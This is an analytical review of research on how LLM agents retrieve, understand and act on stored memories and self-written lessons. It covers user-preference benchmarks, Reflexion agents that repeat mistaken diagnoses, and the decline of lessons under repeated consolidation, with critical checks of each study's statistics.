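Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini passed the Know test but failed the Act test in 722 cases. To find out why, Feng and colleagues repeated the Act test with two kinds of help. First they put the original piece of conversation in the prompt. If the assistant now passed, they called the original failure a retrieval failure. If it still failed, they supplied the preference as a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If it then passed, they called the failure a comprehension failure, because the assistant had been unable to infer the preference from the conversation. If it failed again, they called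 it an application failure. The table gives the percentage of failures of each type.

| How the user revealed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7 | 34.8 | 16.5 |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3 | 69.6 | 19.0 |
| Implied by behaviour | 281 | 24.9 | 60.9 | 14.2 |
| All | 722 | 30.7 | 53.0 | 16.2 |

The retrieval share is probably somewhat too high, because Feng and colleagues selected cases that had failed once, and some of these would have passed on a second try without help. "Comprehension" is an odd label for cases in which the assistant had already stated the preference correctly. This test gave the model raw dialogue, whereas Mem0 answers from the short facts it has extracted. A failure here means the model didn't pick out the allergy while planning a picnic, though it may have understood the same conversation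 when the allergy was the topic.

About 500 replies failed with the original conversation in the prompt, and the plain sentence fixed about 383 of them. The short statement worked better than the raw record it came from, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that raw trajectories worked better than lessons. The two kinds of raw record differ, though. The allergy can be hard to spot among the other details of a conversation about an email, while a successful trajectory shows the actions the agent should imitate.

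### Facts that never reach the prompt

In other cases, the model could have used the fact but never received it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with a tree-nut allergy who asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but a similarity search is unlikely to match a note about allergies to a request for macarons.

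The benchmark has 125 such tasks. For each one, the experimenters inserted the personal fact into a history of 47 chat sessions, and 38 further sessions followed before the memory system had to use it. When the fact was directly in the prompt, GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of the indirect requests correctly. With any of six memory systems instead, it handled at most 14.4%, and with the best of three simpler search methods it handled 16.0%. Yet the systems answered direct questions about the same facts correctly up to 100% of the time.

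Li and colleagues also checked whether the fact was in the prompt when the model answered the indirect request. Across the six systems, the prompt contained the fact in only 0.8% to 12.0% of tasks. Most of the loss therefore happened at retrieval, and models ignoring text in the prompt can explain only a small part of it.

Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their first 1,000 candidate tasks because the facts resembled the requests too closely, so these rates don't measure how often retrieval fails in ordinary use. A correct answer also doesn't always reflect the use of memory. With one search method, the fact was in the prompt in 0.8% of tasks, but the answer was correct in 9.6%. This may be because some answers include general warnings, such as a nut warning in a recipe, and the benchmark doesn't penalize needless ones.

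As a remedy, Li and colleagues had a model rewrite a profile of the user, at most 200 lines long, after each session. The program put the whole profile in every prompt, and success on the indirect requests rose to 68.8%. But a profile helps only if it contains the right facts. MemoryOS, one of the six memory systems, already kept a profile in the prompt, yet the model received the relevant fact in at most 7.2% of tasks.

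ExpeL's lessons are also always in the prompt, yet altering them had little effect on success. So always including lessons about a task in the prompt doesn't guarantee that they will help.

### Asking what could go wrong

Another remedy adds a reasoning step before a second search. *ActMem* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to buy sago palms, which are poisonous to dogs, and has mentioned a puppy that chews everything. The system, also called ActMem, first retrieves facts that resemble the request. A model then considers what harm might follow if the user went ahead, and the system uses the model's answer as a new search query. A warning about dogs resembles a note about a puppy much more than the original request did. The system also follows links between stored facts, some based on similarity and others on cause and effect.

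With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the method that found more of the relevant facts led to fewer correct answers. Ordinary similarity search found 85.57% of the facts and led to correct answers on 61.79% of questions, while ActMem found 71.66% and answered 76.52% correctly. The percentages are consistent with about 247 questions, not the 327 in the benchmark, but the difference in correct answers is too large to be chance for either number of questions.

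It's less clear that ActMem made the model better at using its memory. ActMem also puts the generated warning in the final prompt, so the model reads that the plant is poisonous to dogs just before it answers. Zhang and colleagues tested ActMem with parts removed. Without the reasoning step, it found about 9% less of the evidence, and without the cause-and-effect links, it gave the fewest correct answers. But neither test separates the effect of better retrieval from the effect of seeing the warning.

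The remedy asks what could go wrong, so it is also better suited to finding problems than opportunities. Most of the benchmark's questions involve a danger, a conflict or an obstacle. On questions where an earlier event offers an opportunity, such as something the user could reuse, ActMem answered 61.11% correctly and the best competing system 83.33%.

### Facts that reach the prompt and go unused

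Conversation with a fictional character is a subtler test, because a good reply may have to reflect shared history without mentioning it. *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once said they preferred to be alone when upset, but recently confided that they were nervous about an interview. When the user now says they feel low, a good reply gently asks about the interview.

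Jia and colleagues wrote 511 direct questions about past events and 310 situations in which memory should shape the reply. When they put the relevant memories straight into the prompt, the model answered 96.67% of the direct questions correctly but used the memory appropriately in only 50.65% of the situations. It succeeded in 20.00% of the 35 situations that called for a reply suited to the user's known preferences.

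The researchers' own system, MindMem, keeps notes on the user, the character and their relationship, each linked to the conversations it came from. Before every reply, a small model trained for the purpose reads the notes, writes down what the user may need and selects relevant notes and episodes. Another model then writes the reply. MindMem used memory appropriately in 59.03% of the situations, more often than the reply-writing model did when it simply received the right memories.

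Jia and colleagues audited 100 of MindMem's failed replies. In 36, the relevant memory was in storage but missing from the prompt. In the other 64, the memory was in the prompt, but the reply didn't use it properly. They chose the 100 by quota from five types of situation, so 64% isn't a direct estimate of the rate among all failures. MindMem succeeded in 59.03% of 310 situations and failed in 127. If the audited replies came from that run, only 27 failures went unaudited, so between 64 and 91 of the 127, at least half, were failures to use a memory that was in the prompt.

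MindMem's success suggests that reasoning about the situation before replying helps. When Jia and colleagues removed this stage, appropriate use fell from 59.03% to 29.68%. But they removed the written interpretation, the selected notes and the linked episodes together, so the reasoning may account for only part of the drop. The scores also depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as appropriate, which agreed with the human verdict on 80% of a sample of 60 replies.

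### From facts about a user to lessons about a task

None of these four benchmarks tests whether an agent applies a lesson about how to do a task. Their most transferable finding is that a model can repeat something in its prompt and still fail to act on it, so an agent that can recite a lesson may not follow it.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over, partly because an agent can have good reason to disregard a lesson, which may be wrong or may repeat what the model learned in training. A user's allergy is something the model could not otherwise know, and ignoring it is plainly a mistake. The allergy also matters in a single reply, while a lesson about a search box matters at one moment in a web task that can take 30 steps. By that moment, the prompt also contains everything the agent has done so far.

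Retrieval failures like the macaron one may be rarer with lessons, because an agent usually needs a lesson on a task similar to the one that produced it. They could still occur when a lesson from one app would help in another that looks quite different.

The paired method would work for lessons. For the agent that didn't press Enter in the Anker example, an experimenter could store the advice to press it, ask the agent how to submit a search, and then have it search to see whether it presses Enter. The experimenter would have to compare its behavior in the search with that of an agent that never had the advice, since many agents press Enter anyway.

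Zhao and colleagues suggest two remedies for task lessons but don't test either. One is to write lessons that fit the context and recommend a concrete action. This is plausible, and the very specific flood-risk skill in SkillsBench came with a large gain, but a fair test would compare that skill with a vaguer version. Specific lessons can also cause problems, as the advice against opening an order's details showed, so they should state when they apply as well as what to do.

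They also suggest delivering lessons when the agent needs them instead of all at the start of the prompt. The plain sentence about the user's allergy gives this idea some support, since it reached the model together with the request. An experimenter could test the idea on task lessons by showing an agent the same advice before it starts, just after it types in the search box, or at a random step. The random step would show whether a reminder helps regardless of timing. In practice, the program would also have to recognize the right moment, so late delivery could fail at retrieval too.

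## Logs of agents that repeat a wrong diagnosis of their failures

Better retrieval and better timing can't help when the lesson itself is wrong. The agent in the mug task succeeded despite its wrong diagnosis. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) reanalysed stored logs of Reflexion runs, looking for agents that misdiagnosed a failure and then failed again. They argue that some agents write down a false account of the task, act on it in the next attempt, fail, and write it down again.

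This has been called memory confabulation, after the psychological term for a false memory that a person reports sincerely. The environment resets to the same task before every attempt, so the agent always receives the correct instructions alongside its mistaken notes. For example, an agent told to find a mug might have a note saying that it failed to find a pan.

### The Reflection Repetition Rate

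To find such agents, Dixit and colleagues introduce the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR), which needs only the logs. In a simple version, it is the share of reflections, after the first, that repeat the one before:

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{\text{reflections that repeat the previous one}}{n-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of reflections. The paper's coding results fit this version, because nine reflections form eight neighbouring pairs and every rate given for a coding problem is a multiple of one eighth, apart from rounding.

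Suppose an agent has to put a mug on a desk and writes five reflections:

1. I should have looked for the pan in the cabinets first.
2. Next time I will check the cabinets first for the pan.
3. I should have started with the cabinets to find the pan.
4. I should have looked for the pan in the fridge.
5. Next time I will check the fridge for the pan.

The second note repeats the first, the third repeats the second, and the fifth repeats the fourth, so the rate is 3/4, or 0.75. If notes about the same object always count as a match, the rate is 1. Changing every "pan" to "mug" would leave both figures the same, because the rate measures whether notes repeat, not whether they are wrong.

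A high rate also doesn't show that the agent acted on its notes. The agent may have followed a bad note and failed in the same way. But the model that writes the reflections can see the earlier ones and may have copied them. Or the agent may ignore its notes and fail for the same reason each time, and the model will probably describe those failures in similar words. Telling these apart would require checking whether the agent went looking for a pan.

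### Sixteen repetitive memories

In ALFWorld, a household simulation, 16 of 50 environments had repetitive memories, which Dixit and colleagues call frozen. According to the paper, none of the 121 reflections in these memories named the object that the task required. If agents do use their notes, repetition is especially harmful in this set-up because the program keeps only the last three reflections, and versions of the same mistake can fill all three places.

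The zero is less informative than it looks because the paper uses mention of the correct object as its test for confabulation, so the result may follow partly from how the 16 were selected. A reflection can also be sound without naming the object, as in "I should check every shelf before the drawers". Dixit and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a reflection can name the correct object and still be wrong, as with the mug reflection, which named both the mug and the lamp.

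Repetition correlated with slow solving (*r* = 0.808), so a linear fit on one would account for about 65% of the variation in the other. Hard tasks could produce both, since an agent that can't get past an obstacle has reason to keep describing it. Part of the correlation may also come from how repetition is counted. An agent that succeeds on its first or second attempt has at most one reflection, which can't repeat an earlier one. If such runs are counted as having no repetition, solving quickly guarantees a low repetition rate.

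### Runs with the memory wiped

Wiping the memory and running the agent again is a better test because it changes only the memory. After the wipe, the agents solved two of the 16 environments immediately but still failed the other 14. They had reportedly needed seven and eight trials to solve those two with their memories intact.

Only those two cases suggest that memory did harm. In the other 14, the notes may have been just as false, but the agent still failed without them, so something else was enough to prevent success. The agent may have lacked the skill or had trouble writing commands the simulation accepts.

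Even the two successes could be luck. If memory had no effect and an agent had a one-in-eight chance of solving any of the 16 tasks on each attempt, it would need eight attempts per task on average, and one fresh attempt at each task would solve two of them on average. Both numbers are close to the reported figures. The chance surely differs between tasks, and one in eight is too high for most of the other 14 if the wiped agents attempted them many times. But single runs can't rule out luck, particularly when the experimenters chose the environments because their agents had got stuck.

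A larger experiment shows how often such reversals occur. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o-mini agent in 134 ALFWorld environments, with up to six trials in each. The first trial was the same in every condition and left 58 environments unsolved. In later trials, one agent saw all its reflections and another saw none.

| Outcome by the sixth trial | Environments, of 58 |
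|---|---|
| Both agents succeeded | 11 |
| Only the agent with reflections succeeded | 15 |
| Only the agent without reflections succeeded | 13 |
| Neither succeeded | 19 |

The agent with reflections did slightly better overall, but in 13 of the 58 environments only the agent without them succeeded. At that rate, 16 environments would include three or four such cases, so two are unremarkable. The comparison is loose because these agents had up to five more trials rather than one. Showing that stored reflections do harm in a particular environment would take perhaps 20 runs with them and 20 without.

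### A list of failed actions in place of self-diagnosis

Dixit and colleagues attribute much of the confabulation to how little information ALFWorld gives the agent about why it failed. To fix this, they had a program search each failed trajectory for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and for identical actions repeated in a loop. The program added these actions to the prompt for the next reflection, along with the task and the environment's responses. The model then had to explain each failure in a sentence and write a new plan. They also ran ordinary Reflexion with GPT-4o-mini, whereas they report that the original logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

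| Condition | Reflections naming the object | RRR | Solved, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 0% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Memory wiped | none written beforehand | – | 2 |
| Failed actions listed | 86% | 0.10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflections | 100% | 0.53 | 2 |

Repairing the logs changed the reflections far more than the results. Agents with repaired logs solved one more environment than agents with wiped memory and three more than agents with the original logs. But if three successes were distributed at random among the 32 runs with repaired or original logs, all three would be in runs with repaired logs about 11% of the time.

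The jump to 86% could also occur without the model understanding why it failed. The new prompt states the task on its own line and tells the model to name the exact objects from its record, so the model can mention the object just by following instructions. A fairer comparison would restate the task in both prompts and add the list of failed actions to only one.

GPT-4o-mini named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two environments. It wrote the reflections as numbered lists with headings such as "Clarify Task Requirements", and in one environment it began to issue similar planning text as its actions. It did this for nine trials, and the simulation rejected every one of these actions. The reflections seem to have influenced the model through their format, but their advice did not help it. When its prompt contained the list of failed actions, the same model used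 47 steps on invalid commands, such as "check shelf 1 for book" where the simulation accepts only "go to shelf 1".

### Solving times that don't fit

The paper is inconsistent about whether the original agents solved these environments. In one comparison, they solved 0 of 16. But a table lists their solving times as 2 to 14 trials, and the argument from the wiped memories depends on two environments that took them 7 and 8 trials.

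If the solving times are right, agents whose notes never named the correct object still found it and finished the task. That would suggest that they eventually disregarded their notes, or that the notes were vague rather than false. Neither explanation fits the claim that the agents kept acting on their notes. The solving time of two trials is also odd because, unless the count starts from zero, the agent would have written only one reflection and had no earlier one to repeat.

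The original Reflexion results make a score of 0 of 16 harder to explain, because the best agent that Shinn and colleagues tested left only four environments unsolved. Either the logs come from another run, or most of the 16 were solved. Another run is possible, because the public logs that Shinn and colleagues released include results beyond those in their paper. It would also explain why a solving time can reach 14 trials when the published experiment had 12 rounds. The models also differ, since Shinn and colleagues name GPT-3 as the model for ALFWorld and the reanalysis lists GPT-3.5 Turbo.

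Mismatched task labels could explain several of these oddities. If the labels came from a list in a different order, each set of reflections would be compared with the wrong task. Reflections about a pan would count as false because the label was "mug", even if the agent's real task was to find a pan. The agent could then solve its task on the eighth trial with accurate notes. A numbering mistake is plausible because the sample has 50 environments, but some of those discussed have numbers as high as 118.

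A mismatch would also make the score of zero less surprising. Reflections in the same environment tend to be about the same object, so the 121 reflections amount to about 16 independent comparisons. If two randomly chosen tasks shared an object one time in 20, all 16 comparisons would fail about 44% of the time. The new GPT-4o-mini runs, where the labels presumably came with the tasks, scored 100%.

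The labels may still be correct, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker model and may really have lost track of its task. Comparing the line in each trajectory that begins "Your task is to:" with the reflections that follow would test this. If the labels are wrong, the wiping experiment is also in doubt, because it may have compared an old run on one task with a new run on another.

The paper has had limited scrutiny because it appeared at an ICML 2026 workshop, not in the main conference. The workshop's website, FAGEN's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026), describes the venue as non-archival, so authors can publish a fuller version elsewhere.

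### Reflections on detailed feedback

Coding agents learn more than the fact that they failed, because a failed test shows which input gave the wrong result. Dixit and colleagues still found repetitive memories in 4 of 23 HumanEval problems. They tried a similar repair there, including the exact error in the feedback.

| Problem | RRR before | RRR after | Solved before | Solved after | Later reflections citing the error |
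|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.75 | no | no | 9 of 9 |
| 77 | 0.50 | 1.00 | yes | no | 9 of 9 |
| 84 | 0.75 | 0.00 | no | yes | 0 of 0 |
| 87 | 0.62 | 0.00 | yes | yes | 0 of 0 |

After the repair, the reflections became more repetitive on the two problems where the agent wrote any, and all of them cited the real error. The average rate still fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but this apparent improvement includes problems 84 and 87, where the agent apparently wrote no reflections and so must have succeeded on its first attempt. The repair can't have caused those successes, because they came before the agent had any feedback.

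The repetition rate therefore means different things in the two settings. In ALFWorld, the paper treats it as a sign of a false belief about the task. On problems 32 and 77, it may come from an agent that correctly reports the same failed test nine times but can't fix the code. A designer can also lower the rate without improving the diagnoses. The Reflexion baseline's prompt in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) forbids the model to repeat earlier lessons. An agent under that rule could give a new wrong explanation after every failure and have a repetition rate of 0.

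*MAR* (2025) provides independent evidence that test results don't always keep a coding agent on its task. In the HumanEval problem "double_the_difference", the task is to sum the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent took the name literally and wrote in its reflection that the function should double the difference between the elements. The log shows that its next attempt implemented this invented specification and moved further from the right answer. *MAR* calls this a recurring failure, though a single example doesn't show how common it is.

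Pointing to the failed step may not be enough either. *BenchTrace* (2026) divides a reflection into judgments of whether something went wrong, at which step, and why. Agents that got all three right were significantly better at avoiding the same failure later. Almost all agents noticed that something had gone wrong, so that judgment did not predict whether they would avoid the failure. Finding the right step was, on its own, associated with being *worse* at avoiding it, possibly because an agent with the wrong explanation then changes the wrong thing. These are correlations, and some failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid. The findings are consistent with the modest results of the ALFWorld repair, which identifies what failed but leaves the agent to work out why.

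### Repetition and retries in other studies

Two other studies found that reflection often changes little, though neither concerns notes stored for later attempts. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) had models revise their answers to an open-ended task and found that when a revised answer failed, the failure was in the same category as the original one 85.36% of the time. Some of these matches would occur by chance. For example, if 80% of all failures belonged to one category, two unrelated failures would match at least 64% of the time. The models did better with outside signals that narrowed the possible solutions, which supports the case for more specific feedback.

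In *ReFlect* (2026), models had to review their own reasoning at intervals within a single run. Over 90% of the reviews were stock statements that everything was on track. Reflection changed the answer in 1 of 60 runs with a Qwen model and in none of 60 with a Llama model. The models seldom diagnosed a problem at all, which is nearly the opposite of confabulating a false diagnosis and repeating it.

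The experiments by Bai and colleagues come closest to testing whether stored reflections keep an agent stuck. In ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections had solved 76.1% of the environments by the third trial and solved no more in the remaining three. A second agent also wrote reflections, but the program hid them before each new trial with a probability of one in four. It solved 81.3%, seven more environments than the first agent. An agent that never saw its reflections solved 74.6%. Occasional attempts without the reflections may have helped some stuck runs succeed, but the difference of seven environments could also be due to chance.

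Reflections helped only some of the models. Bai and colleagues compared Reflexion with plain retries on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. All agents had six trials, and the table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
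| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 |

GPT-5.4 nano gained 16 points on WebShop with reflections (95% interval 8 to 25), so reflections can now help on a test where they made no visible difference in 2023. The declines with GLM-4.7-FlashX are small enough to be noise, but one WebShop log shows how reflections can lower scores. The agent with a reflection failed all five of its remaining trials, while the agent without one tried a different product and succeeded on its second trial.

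## Long runs in which agents rewrite and reuse their own lessons

A Reflexion agent holds at most a few reflections on a single task. An agent that works through hundreds of different tasks would collect more notes than it could read. Many memory systems therefore consolidate these notes by having a model merge the records of many episodes into a short list of general lessons, which it rewrites as new episodes arrive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of repeated consolidation in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. The lessons usually helped at first, then became less useful, and sometimes left the agent performing worse than it did with no memory.

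That decline is relevant to whether agents act on lessons. If an agent does worse with lessons than without them, the lessons must be influencing it, because text that an agent ignores can't lower its score. This inference requires an accurate score for the agent without memory, and some evidence that the content of the lessons did the harm, since any long text in the prompt might distract a model.

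### One pass or a stream of updates

Zhang and colleagues ran their most controlled tests on puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. A program builds each puzzle from one of six families and one of seven skills. The family determines which objects in the grid matter (such as the largest one, or those inside a frame), and the skill determines what happens to them (such as a change of colour). The agent sees ten examples and writes a Python function that turns each input grid into its output.

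In one-pass consolidation, a model reads all the solved puzzles together and writes the memory in a single update. In streamed consolidation, it updates the memory after each puzzle or small batch, so each update starts from the memory the previous one produced. In the main test, both versions worked from correct solutions to the same puzzles, so incorrect solutions can't explain a difference between them.

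Some agents also had a second store for complete solved puzzles, or episodes. Zhang and colleagues tested three regimes for managing memory. In the automatic regime, the model chose at each step whether to retain an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate episodes into a lesson. In the forced regime, it had to consolidate every round and lost the episodes afterwards. In the third, it could only retain and delete.

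### Nineteen problems that GPT-5.4 had already solved

In the paper's best-known result, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of 19 puzzles that it had solved without any memory. This was after ten rounds of streamed consolidation over the same puzzles, with the correct solutions available at every step. With one-pass memory, it stayed at or near 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory from the full set.

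The paper is inconsistent about the size of the drop. GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of the puzzles according to the abstract but 46% according to the introduction, and a later passage gives 54% as its success rate. A score of 52.6% is 10 out of 19, a failure rate of 47.4%, so the abstract seems to give the success rate as the failure rate.

A bigger problem is that 100% is probably too high a baseline. Zhang and colleagues chose the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once won't necessarily solve it again. Over ten runs on 50 test puzzles, GPT-5.4 without memory averaged 38.6%, or about 19 puzzles per run, so the 19 may be the ones it got right in a single run. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the memory experiment ten times, one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and streamed memory 55.8%. The 14-point difference is well outside the variation between runs, so how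 the model updates its memory does matter. But the table of repeated runs doesn't include an agent without memory on these 19 puzzles. Such an agent might have scored around 60%, in which case the streamed lessons did little net harm.

Another ten-run experiment does have that row. It covers 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory.

| Memory | Average solved per run (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
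|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| Lessons after 1 round | 55.1 | 22 |
| Lessons after 10 rounds | 38.5 | 20 |

The 20-point fall from the first row to the last is many times larger than chance would produce. The selection of puzzles inflates the first row a little, because Zhang and colleagues kept only puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in that row's runs. But it can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because neither score affected which puzzles were kept.

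In the middle row, one round of lessons seems to have made some puzzles much easier for GPT-5.4 and stopped it from solving others. The agent never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles in ten runs, so to keep the average at 55.1%, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The average had hardly moved, which makes this a real case of rescued and broken tasks cancelling out in the success rate.

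The lessons may not account for all 11 unsolved puzzles, depending on how Zhang and colleagues chose the 33. The paper describes the 33 as puzzles with a success rate of at least 50% without memory, and such a puzzle would almost never go unsolved ten times in a row by chance. But 58.5% of 33 is 19.3, exactly the average number that GPT-5.4 solved out of all 50, so the 33 appear to be every puzzle it solved at least once. Some of them could then be puzzles it rarely solves, and perhaps five might go unsolved in another ten runs without memory. That still leaves about half of the 11 unexplained.

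### Bad advice or too much text

The one-pass control partly rules out distraction as an explanation. If any block of lessons distracted the model, one-pass lessons should have done so too, but agents did better with one-pass lessons than with streamed ones. The control would be stronger if the two memories were equally long, since a longer memory could distract more.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of length by filling the prompt with unrelated puzzles. GPT-5.4 scored 28.2% with 400 of these puzzles (about 99,000 tokens) and 24.6% with 3,200 (about 790,000 tokens). They conclude that length isn't the cause of the decline. But both prompts were very long, and GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without any padding or memory. If the padded and unpadded runs used the same test puzzles and settings, the first 400 unrelated puzzles lowered its score by about ten points. Irrelevant text may therefore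 do some harm, most of it before the prompt reaches 99,000 tokens.

Length can't explain the harm in every case, though, because some of the damaging memories were tiny. After ten passes over 19 puzzles, one of GPT-5.4's memories had shrunk to a single lesson of about 50 words, which covered only one of the six families. The lesson was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it along with everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. Zhang and colleagues gave the model a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without the lesson, it wrote a short function that did this and got all ten test grids right. When it had the lesson, it wrote code that picked the largest object as the frame, kept only what lay inside and hollowed it out, and got all ten wrong.

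In a similar case, the model had two lessons after a stream of 250 puzzles, both about keeping the objects whose shape occurs most often. The new puzzle required it to keep the largest object. With the lessons, the model wrote code with much the same structure as it did without them, but selected objects by how often their shape occurred instead of by size. Its score fell from ten out of ten test grids to two.

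These are single examples, and Zhang and colleagues picked them to illustrate failure. But they are good evidence that the agents used the lessons, because each lesson's particular procedure appears step by step in the code. A model that was merely distracted would be unlikely to start counting shapes. The lessons were quite sound for the puzzle families they came from, but the agents went wrong by following them on puzzles where they didn't apply.

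A larger experiment, in ALFWorld, shows that the content of the lessons affects performance. GPT-5.4 wrote the first ten lessons in a memory that could hold up to 50, and the much weaker GPT-5 nano then updated it 200 times. Three Qwen3.5 models used the memory on 48 household tasks. The smallest model completed 15 tasks without memory, 35 with the lessons after 20 updates, and 15 with the lessons after 200. The largest completed 19 without memory, 41 with the starting lessons, and 22 with the final ones.

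The memory held 42 lessons at stage 20 and 38 at stage 200, so the number of lessons doesn't explain the smallest model's loss of 20 tasks. But their content had changed. At stage 20, the lessons gave specific advice, for example, that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. At stage 200, 21 of the 38 began with an instruction to light every target with the desk lamp, which helps with only one of the six types of task. Two of the other lessons were identical.

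These differences are much larger than those Zhao, Wang and colleagues found when they replaced lessons with symbols. Their ALFWorld agents also had trajectories to imitate, whereas the Qwen models had only the lessons, and an agent may depend on its lessons much more when it has no worked example. But the ReasoningBank agents in the symbol test had no trajectories either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

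Attempts to repair the damage also suggest that agents act on their lessons. Zhang and colleagues automatically searched for a better prompt for an agent with heavily rewritten lessons. The winning prompt told the model to treat any strategy it received as a tentative hint and to work out the rule from the examples first. The score rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. Part of the gain may come from the advice about examples, which would also help an agent with no memory. But a warning to distrust the lessons would make little sense as a remedy if the model had been ignoring them.

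### Stronger models that manage their own memory

Most of these lessons came from a fixed consolidation procedure, so a more capable agent might avoid the damage if it managed its own notes. Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models full control over their memory in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with the largest reasoning budget each model allows. Each model worked through 400 steps, and the table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles solved.

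| Model | No memory | Peak | Step of the peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four models finished below their peaks, but the peak is the highest of several noisy scores, so the final score will nearly always be lower even if nothing has changed. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the 22-point drops for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it could explain the drops of 10 and 12 points for the other two.

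Harm can be evidence that lessons influenced an agent, but only if the agent scores lower than it did without memory. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ended 10 points below their scores without memory, GLM 5.2 ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above, so the table's caption is wrong that every model fell to or below that score. With 50 puzzles and independent runs, the 95% margin of error on a 10-point difference is about 17 points, so no single model's result is good evidence that lessons made an agent perform worse than having none.

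The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' survey of seven published memory systems, including ACE, Mem0 and Agent Workflow Memory. They report that every system declined from its peak in at least one setting. No score can be higher than the peak, so noise alone could produce this result. Some declines are too large for noise to explain, such as ACE's 50-point drop on AppWorld with GPT-5.4 mini, but several are under four points.

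Streamed lessons also didn't generally make GPT-5.4 perform worse than it did without memory on puzzles it hadn't seen. After 400 steps, its ten-run averages ranged from 39.8% to 59.0%, depending on batch size and whether consolidation was compulsory, compared with 38.6% without memory. The clearest harm was on puzzles it could already solve.

### What the updates do to a lesson

To find out which part of an update causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues limited what the model could see or change as it processed one puzzle at a time.

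| What the model could do | Success after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| See and rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2 |
| See earlier lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0 |
| See, add and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0 |
| Add new lessons without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, about a fifth of the distance to the bottom row, while hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. Showing the model its old lessons while it wrote new ones seems to have done more harm than the rewriting. These results don't support the paper's claims that rewriting is the most damaging single step and that forbidding it recovers most of the loss.

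That would fit with mistakes passing directly from old lessons to new ones. But when the model processed eight puzzles at a time, hiding the old lessons lowered the score slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing old lessons also helps by showing where new material belongs, and that this outweighs the harm when updates are less frequent. The explanation is reasonable, but the restricted conditions appear to be single runs on 50 puzzles, so a reversal of a few points could be noise.

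The bottom row is consistent with other results that favour keeping whole episodes. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with a full set of other models' past runs in the prompt. With lessons from three consolidation systems, it scored between 57.1% and 75.3%. The "raw" runs in this comparison were also summaries, one for each episode, so merging episodes that don't belong together may do more harm than turning experience into prose.

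Agents that can choose seem to prefer episodes too. In the automatic regime, the model quickly filled its store of episodes and wrote few lessons, and agents that could only retain and delete did as well or better. According to the abstract, agents with a choice were twice as accurate as those that had to consolidate. The ten-run averages don't show such a gap. With one puzzle per update, the automatic regime scored 49.0% and the forced one 43.2%, and with larger batches the forced regime was slightly ahead. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the repeated runs tested only the lessons, without the retained episodes.

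Consolidation can also defeat a system's own safeguards. ExpeL counts votes for each lesson so that it can delete the ones with few votes. In one long run, the top lesson had 99 votes. It began as specific advice about examining an object with a lamp, but successive edits turned it into a recommendation to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal. Each edit added a vote and kept the existing ones, even when the meaning changed, so most of the votes were for earlier versions that gave different advice.

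### How a deleted mistake can return

If a bad lesson shapes what an agent does, deleting the lesson may not be enough. Wang and colleagues describe a process they call error reproduction, in which an old lesson's mistake reappears in a new lesson by way of the trajectories that the old one influenced. It differs from the copying of mistakes between past runs because the error is written down again as general advice. A household example shows how it could work:

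1. The memory contains a false lesson, "Put food on the table before you heat it."
2. The agent retrieves this lesson, puts an egg on the table and tries to heat it. Nothing happens, because the simulation only lets it heat an object it is holding. It eventually picks the egg up, heats it and finishes the task.
3. The program stores the trajectory and marks it as a success.
4. A maintenance program finds the false lesson and deletes it.
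5. A model reads the successful trajectory, sees that the agent began by putting the egg on the table, and writes a new lesson that recommends doing so.

The model that wrote the new lesson never had the old one in its input. Step 2 also requires the agent to act on the lesson, because a lesson it ignored would not affect the trajectory.

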